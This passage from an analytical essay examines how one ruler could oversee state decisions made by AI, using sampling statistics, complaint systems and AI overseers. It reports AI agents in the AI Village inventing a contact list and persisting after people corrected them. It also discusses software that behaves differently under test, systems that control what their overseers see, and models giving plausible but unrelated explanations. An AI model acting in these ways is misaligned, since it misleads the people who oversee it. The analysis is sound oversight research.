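The scenarios describe totals a state might reach but not how quickly. Naito models the growth of reviewers' workload, W = V × L, where L is the time needed to review one item. If the number of items grows at a yearly rate g_V and the time per item at g_L, then after t years

W(t) = W₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ, where 1 + g = (1 + g_V)(1 + g_L).

Naito lets reviewing capacity grow by a constant amount each year as an institution hires and trains people. A single ruler's capacity, C, stays fixed. His coverage, C ÷ W, then halves every

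ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

If the number of decisions grows 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262). A ruler who can check every decision today, and who keeps working at the same pace, could check half of them after 2.6 years, a quarter after 5.3 years, and about 7% after ten.

The town from the first worked example issued 1,000 permits a year, and its ruler needed only 10,000 of his 180,000 minutes to read the files. He has 18 times the capacity he needs. If the workload grows by 30% a year, he still runs out of time after

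ln 18 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 11 years.

Doubling his capacity, for instance with an assistant who prepares files so well that he reads them twice as fast, would offset only 2.6 years of growth. Even a permanent 95% cut in his workload would offset only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works much better. If annual growth falls from 30% to 15%, his coverage halves every five years instead of every 2.6, and if growth stops, his coverage stops falling. Naito draws the same lesson for institutions, where hiring more reviewers only delays the overload unless their number keeps growing at the same percentage rate as the work.

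The 30% is only an example. In his simulations, Naito assumes that volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per item by 10% to 40%, so the workload grows by 21% to 78% a year. Coverage would halve in 3.6 years at the low end and 1.2 years at the high end. He says there is no direct evidence for the growth in time per item. The range for volume rests partly on the preprint study, which measured a one-time increase when authors adopted AI, so he had to guess how quickly adoption would spread.

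The model also assumes open submission, which applies to only part of a ruler's caseload. A ruler can't easily stop people from applying for permits or appealing against fines, but he can cancel a reassessment programme by signing an order. Australia's government ended one source of new debts in November 2019 when it stopped relying on averaged income.

Because the state controls these decisions, their number may also grow much faster than the model assumes. Centrelink planned to go from 20,000 investigations to 783,000 assessments within about a year. At 30% a year, the same increase would take 14 years. The number of decisions that a state starts itself probably stays flat until somebody switches on a new system and then jumps, rather than growing smoothly.

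Limiting applications doesn't always work either. Naito warns that applicants who are allowed to file only a few will put more into each, so V stays constant while L rises. When the European Patent Office started charging more in 2008 for applications with many claims, applicants cut the number of claims but kept the scope of the protection they asked for, a kind of rewriting that an AI assistant can do in seconds.

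Better accuracy may not offset a higher volume of applications. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

### Rules that remove decisions

A government could also use cheap computing to make fewer decisions. The simplest way is to stop requiring permission for some things. Nearly half of recent planning decisions in England concerned alterations to people's own homes. England already lets owners build many small extensions without applying, and a wider general permission could remove more than 100,000 decisions a year. It would lead to some disputes about whether an extension fits the rule, but probably far fewer than the decisions it removed.

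Automatic payments have a similar effect, as Britain found when it restricted one. Until 2024 nearly every pensioner received a Winter Fuel Payment without proving a low income. That July the government announced that pensioners in England and Wales would get it only if they received Pension Credit or another means-tested benefit. Over the next 30 weeks the Department for Work and Pensions received about 235,000 claims for Pension Credit, 81% more than in the same period a year earlier. In 2025 the government restored the payment for most pensioners and arranged to recover it through the tax system from those with incomes above £35,000.

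AI could make such simplification easier. It could search thousands of pages of regulations for permits that officials almost never refuse, which are good candidates for abolition. The UAE's cabinet adopted a code for "Zero Bureaucracy" at the meeting where it announced the agentic AI plan, along with a policy of collecting people's data once and sharing it between offices. Shared data could raise or lower the number of decisions. It lets the state pay a benefit without an application, but also reassess someone every night without asking them for a payslip.

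Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the government wants, and falling costs favour more decisions. When each case costs $16, a flat payment to everyone may be cheaper than deciding who qualifies. When each case costs 6 cents, a finance minister can have every recipient's eligibility checked monthly and save money if the checks stop even a few payments. A ruler who wants to monitor his officials has a reason to prefer simple rules, but he may overlook it when a minister shows him the savings.

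*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) offers another reason why a larger V might matter less. American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, and Caputo proposes that they keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and a large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies. Since one audit can cover many decisions, the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The ruler would, in effect, review a system as he might review a table of rates.

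This is the strongest argument against treating a rising V as a loss of control, and Robodebt supports it up to a point. The fault lay in a single formula, so nobody needed to read 433,000 files to find it. But the Ombudsman's office examined the system in early 2017. Meers and colleagues noted that averaging could overstate or understate a debt, yet the office was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The formula stayed in use for more than two years after that.

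## The share one ruler could inspect, and what it would reveal

On the most generous time budget, one ruler can read 18,000 files a year. The share of decisions he could review in each of the three British scenarios is this total, or the total for one of the other three depths of review, divided by the number of decisions in that scenario.

| Scenario | Decisions a year | Glance | Summary | File | Decided afresh |
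|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decisions, by machine | 143 million | 1 in 66 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 95,000 |
| Every decision remade monthly | 1.7 billion | 1 in 790 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Every resident checked daily in ten fields | 252 billion | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 168 million |

In the top row, the ruler could review about 1.5% of decisions at a glance, 0.13% by summary, 0.013% by reading the file and 0.001% by deciding afresh. These shares already apply today, because clerks and ordinary software make those 143 million decisions now. A ruler of Britain who banned AI tomorrow could still read only one file in 7,900.

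The bottom row counts checks. If only one in a thousand leads to a decision, he can read one file in 14,000.

Reading the files behind all 143 million decisions would take about 7,900 people working the ruler's schedule, and a state the size of Britain could afford to hire them. Reviewing the daily checks would take 14 million people, a fifth of the population. One person could read every file only in a tiny country. At Britain's rate of about two decisions per resident, the 18,000 files one person could read would cover about 8,700 people, less than a quarter of the population of Liechtenstein.

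### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others at ten hours a day for 300 days, ten minutes per file, and 143 million decisions.

| Input | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time: 1 hour on 250 days, or 10 hours on 300 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 7,900 | 12 |
| Time per file: 20 minutes, or 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 5 |
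| Count of today's decisions: 960 million (the Swedish rate), or 143 million | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 7,900 | 7 |
| Depth: deciding afresh, or a glance | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 66 | 1,440 |
| How often the state decides: daily checks, or as now | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 7,900 | 1,760 |

How much the ruler reads matters much less than the depth of review or the frequency of decisions. Raising his reading from the low budget to the high one lets him cover twelve times as much, but a switch to monthly decisions cancels that gain.

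Reviewing more decisions less thoroughly helps less than the number reviewed implies, because a glance finds fewer errors than reading the file. The ruler can glance at 120 decisions in the time it takes to read one file, so glancing finds more errors overall only if it catches more than one in 120 of the errors that reading the files would reveal.

Under any realistic combination of these inputs, one ruler could review far less than is needed where human checking is the main safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

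### What a clean sample proves

A very small share can still tell the ruler a lot if he picks the files at random. Suppose he reads 18,000 and finds that 2% are wrong. The 95% range for the error rate in the whole state is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share of wrong files in his sample and n is the number he read. This gives a range of 1.8% to 2.2%. V, the number of decisions the state makes, doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,000 files measure the error rate about as precisely among 252 billion decisions as among 143 million. Even 1,500 cases decided afresh would put it between 1.3% and 2.7%. For learning how often a state makes ordinary mistakes, low coverage hardly matters.

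It matters more when he finds nothing. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, work out what doctors can conclude when no patient in a small trial suffers a particular side effect, and the same reasoning works for files. If a share π of all decisions is wrong, a random file is sound with probability 1 − π, and n random files are all sound with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

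(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. With 18,000 clean files, the bound is 3 ÷ 18,000, or one decision in 6,000. Among 143 million decisions, up to about 24,000 could still be wrong. A ruler who wanted 99% confidence would have to allow for about 37,000. If the state remade every decision monthly, the bound from the same sample would be 286,000 wrong decisions at 95% confidence.

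The bound is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody observed in a trial look more common than they are.

The bound also assumes that the ruler recognises every error he reads. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the ruler overlooks 30% of the errors he reads, as people did with the rarest targets in the search experiments, his 18,000 files count as only 12,600 and the bound rises to 34,000. He can't judge how many errors he misses from how confident he feels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because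 they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed them.

### Small and deliberate schemes

People who corrupt decisions on purpose have every reason to keep the number small. Suppose somebody tampers with 1,000 of the 143 million. The chance that a random 18,000 files include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 18,000 ÷ 143,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 12%.

The part in brackets is the chance that one corrupted decision stays out of the sample. Raising it to the power of 1,000 gives the chance that all 1,000 do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one gets in. If the ruler overlooks 30% of the bad files he reads, his chance of discovering the scheme falls to about 8%. A scheme would have to corrupt about 24,000 decisions before his sample had a 95% chance of including one. This matches the ceiling after a clean sample because both figures are the number of bad decisions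 that a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of hitting.

The longer a scheme continues, the more likely the ruler is to see one of its corrupted decisions. If it corrupts 1,000 decisions a year, he has a 72% chance of seeing at least one within ten years. But the schemes a ruler fears most can be very small. If an official has altered the tax system to harass 50 of his rivals, the ruler has a 0.6% chance of finding one of those cases in a year's sample.

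Random checks at this rate also deter very little. An official who sells one permit for $1,000 faces a 1 in 7,944 chance that the ruler will open that file. If he cares only about money, only a fine of more than $7.9 million would deter him. A ruler who relied on such checks alone would have to punish very harshly, and in an AI-run administration the punishments could deter only the people who configure the software.

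### Whether low coverage means lost control

So the ruler can measure common errors well but will usually miss small schemes. It doesn't follow that he has lost control. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the US Congress loses control by leaving most of the detail of policy to agencies. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others point to how much oversight Congress carries out and assume that this is enough to limit the problem.

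A ruler could review the decisions with the highest stakes, such as detentions, instead of a random sample. This works as long as those decisions are few, but there may be too many. At the European rate of 0.6 award notices per 1,000 residents, a country of Britain's size would award about 41,000 large contracts a year, and reading their files would take more than twice the time he has.

A ruler could also review people instead of decisions. Yongle heard about roughly 24,100 officials in 1423. Spending ten minutes on each man's record would have taken 241,000 minutes, a third more than the 180,000 in the high budget. Reviewing only the 1,500 or so in the capital would have taken 25 ten-hour days. An AI-run administration might depend on a few hundred people who build and configure its systems, and a ruler could get to know all of them. Each would have far more power than any Ming official,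 since one change to a setting can affect millions of cases.

### Complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrols", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarms", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups object when an agency does something wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators who seem to neglect oversight may just prefer alarms, which leave most of the searching to the people affected. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

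The ruler would find far more errors per hour by reading files that drew complaints than by reading files at random. If 2% of decisions are wrong and 40% of complaints are justified, 18,000 random files contain about 360 errors, while 18,000 complaint files contain 7,200.

There may still be too many complaints for the ruler to read. If one in twenty of the 2.86 million wrong decisions leads to a complaint, there would be 143,000 justified complaints. If 40% of all complaints are justified, the total would be about 357,000. The ruler could read 5% of them, so he would have to sample the complaints too.

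He also cannot work out an error rate from complaints. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that tells drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. Similarly, if complaints to a ruler double, his officials may be making twice as many mistakes, or complaining may have become easier because the form is now online.

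Some errors never produce a complaint because they please everyone involved. A builder who bribes an inspector to pass a dangerous wall won't report it. A losing bidder may protest a corrupt contract, but nobody visibly loses when an official cancels a friend's tax debt. So a ruler who worries mostly about corruption may receive no complaints in the cases he cares about.

Complaints also depend on people daring to make them. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city whose residents report no burglaries. If nearly everyone has answered, and answered truthfully, burglary there is probably rare. People in a dictatorship may not answer truthfully. Human Rights Watch reported in *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) that Chinese officials abducted people who had come to Beijing with grievances and held them in secret "black jails". One motive was that superiors penalised local officials when many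 petitioners came from their area. The penalties were supposed to make officials deal with grievances, but they gave officials a reason to hide grievances instead.

A dictator has some reason to protect people who complain. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that a dictator who can't rely on oil revenue needs competent officials, and so tolerates a freer press to learn how they perform. But a press that can expose a governor can usually embarrass the ruler too, so he may well choose to go without the information.

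### One model making the same mistake

Replacing thousands of officials with one AI model could make mistakes easier for the ruler to find, because the model may repeat them across many files. Suppose instead that 45,000 clerks make the 143 million decisions, about 3,200 each per year. The ruler's random sample of 18,000 files averages 0.4 per clerk, so it includes no files from about two-thirds of them. If one clerk wrongly refuses every tenth applicant, she makes about 320 wrong refusals a year, and the ruler has a 4% chance of seeing even one.

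If one model makes all the decisions and wrongly refuses one case in 10,000, it makes 14,300 wrongful refusals, and the ruler has an 83% chance of seeing at least one. The mistake is also easier to correct. Caputo points out that correcting one biased official's decision on appeal does little for the system and may not even change that official's later decisions, whereas a correction to an algorithm applies to every case it handles.

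This advantage is real, but the model is easier to catch largely because it has done 45 times as much damage as the clerk. The people it refuses also have nowhere else to try. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The gap shows that a second opinion from a similar source is worth little, though it doesn't measure unfairness, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

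A model also doesn't always repeat its mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Over five runs with nothing changed, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. If an administration behaved like that, it could decide a case badly, then decide it well when the ruler asked it to repeat the decision.

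The ruler must also recognise the mistake. If he sees the same odd result in 50 files, he may assume the law requires it and let it stand, much as Australia's Ombudsman let Robodebt's income averaging stand.

### Who chooses what the ruler sees

The sampling formulas hold only if the ruler draws the files himself. If 2% of 143 million decisions are wrong, about 140 million are sound, and a system that chose which files he read could send him 18,000 sound ones every year indefinitely. He would find no errors, but he couldn't conclude from this that errors were rare. Caputo makes a similar point about Congress: agencies mostly control the production of the records that legislators use to oversee them.

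This can happen without any wish to deceive. Reid and colleagues recommend letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the ones that are irreversible, unusual or uncertain. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as uncertain. In Yorke's experiment, eight set-ups of the same model had almost the same accuracy, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yet a rule that flagged any output with a confidence score below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of the outputs to a human under one set-up and 41% under another. Part of this spread arose because, in some set-ups, Yorke took the score from a point in the text before the final answer. Out of 143 million decisions, the two shares would be 1.3 million and 59 million. Both are far too many for one person to review, so another rule would have to pick the 18,000 the ruler reviews.

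The ruler can guard against being misled by choosing the cases with dice, and by asking the person affected for their copy of the letter as well as asking the office for its file. To stop officials from altering a file after he asks for it, he could require every office to lodge a digital fingerprint of each file with an outside body on the day of the decision. Changing even one letter of the file would change the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint would prove that the file had not been changed since that day, but the file could still have been false when it was lodged.

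The draw can't include a case that is missing from the register, and the system that makes the decisions may also report how many there were. The ruler can test the total by asking 1,000 randomly chosen residents what the state decided about them last year. Together they should remember about 2,000 decisions, which he can look up in the register. If the register leaves out 9% of all decisions, about 190 of theirs will be missing. If none are missing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 2,000 for the share left out, or about 215,000 decisions. This only works for decisions that people know about, so it would miss a secret wiretap.

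Records can also be wrong without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An entry in a government register that one agent wrote and others relied on could also refer to something that doesn't exist.

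Even a complete and genuine file may not contain the real reason for a decision. Caputo warns that language models can produce plausible explanations that had nothing to do with the result, and that human officials do this too. He suggests comparing the stated reasons with how the system behaves in similar cases. A ruler could submit the same application twice with only the surname changed, and repeat the test thousands of times. He couldn't do this with a clerk, who would remember the first application.

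But software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The ruler could similarly find real applicants and check what happened to them.

### Checking the AI overseers

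Caputo's main answer to the shortage of human attention is to have AI systems review the decisions of other AI systems. Such an overseer could in theory examine every case instead of a sample, and look for inconsistencies between offices and changes over time. People would then concentrate on the cases it flagged. Caputo argues that the realistic alternative is often "not human review but no review", and the coverage table supports him. At 6 cents a case, reviewing all 143 million decisions would cost $8.6 million a year, which any large state could afford.

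Naito replies that a checker which can itself be wrong also needs checking, and that a person who approves decisions because an unverified program has passed them is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This is right about what the ruler can know. If the ruler reads 18,000 random files that the overseer has passed and finds no errors, the highest error rate he can't rule out is still one in 6,000, the same as without the overseer. But the overseer may greatly reduce the number of errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong and it catches 90% of those, the number left falls from 2.86 million to 286,000.

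Testing the overseer is easier than testing the whole administration. The ruler's staff could give it 3,000 cases with planted faults. If it caught them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate for similar faults below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence.

More seriously, the overseer may share the blind spots of the system it checks. In one of the data sets that Kim and colleagues studied, 71 language models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever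 it would have made the same mistake.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, since good models that agreed on the right answer would be marked wrong together. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a different measure of similarity, also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. On 191 of Yorke's 1,200 questions, all eight set-ups agreed with each other and disagreed with the human coders. When the set-ups were unanimous, they differed from the human label about a fifth of the time. That test used a single model, so it shows how little one gains by asking the same system in eight ways. It did not compare systems from different makers.

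Adding more overseers helps only if their errors differ. If k checkers give numerical estimates and any two of them have errors with a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent checkers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from three companies' models on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.3. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth up to five.

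Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, whereas the facts in a benefit claim can mostly be checked. The human figures also come from a different study, and all of these experiments used models well behind today's best. The trend towards more similar mistakes suggests newer models could be worse in this respect, but nobody has yet shown this for government files.

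A ruler could hire people to check the overseers, and these people's errors would probably be less alike, but he would need to make sure they did the work themselves. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference where human experts are supposed to judge the papers. A clerk with 60 files to read by evening may well ask a language model to summarise them, possibly the same one that made the decisions.

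Caputo accepts that his proposal would fail if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems, because his dossiers would then become one more layer of paperwork. There is no good evidence yet on whether costs rise this way.
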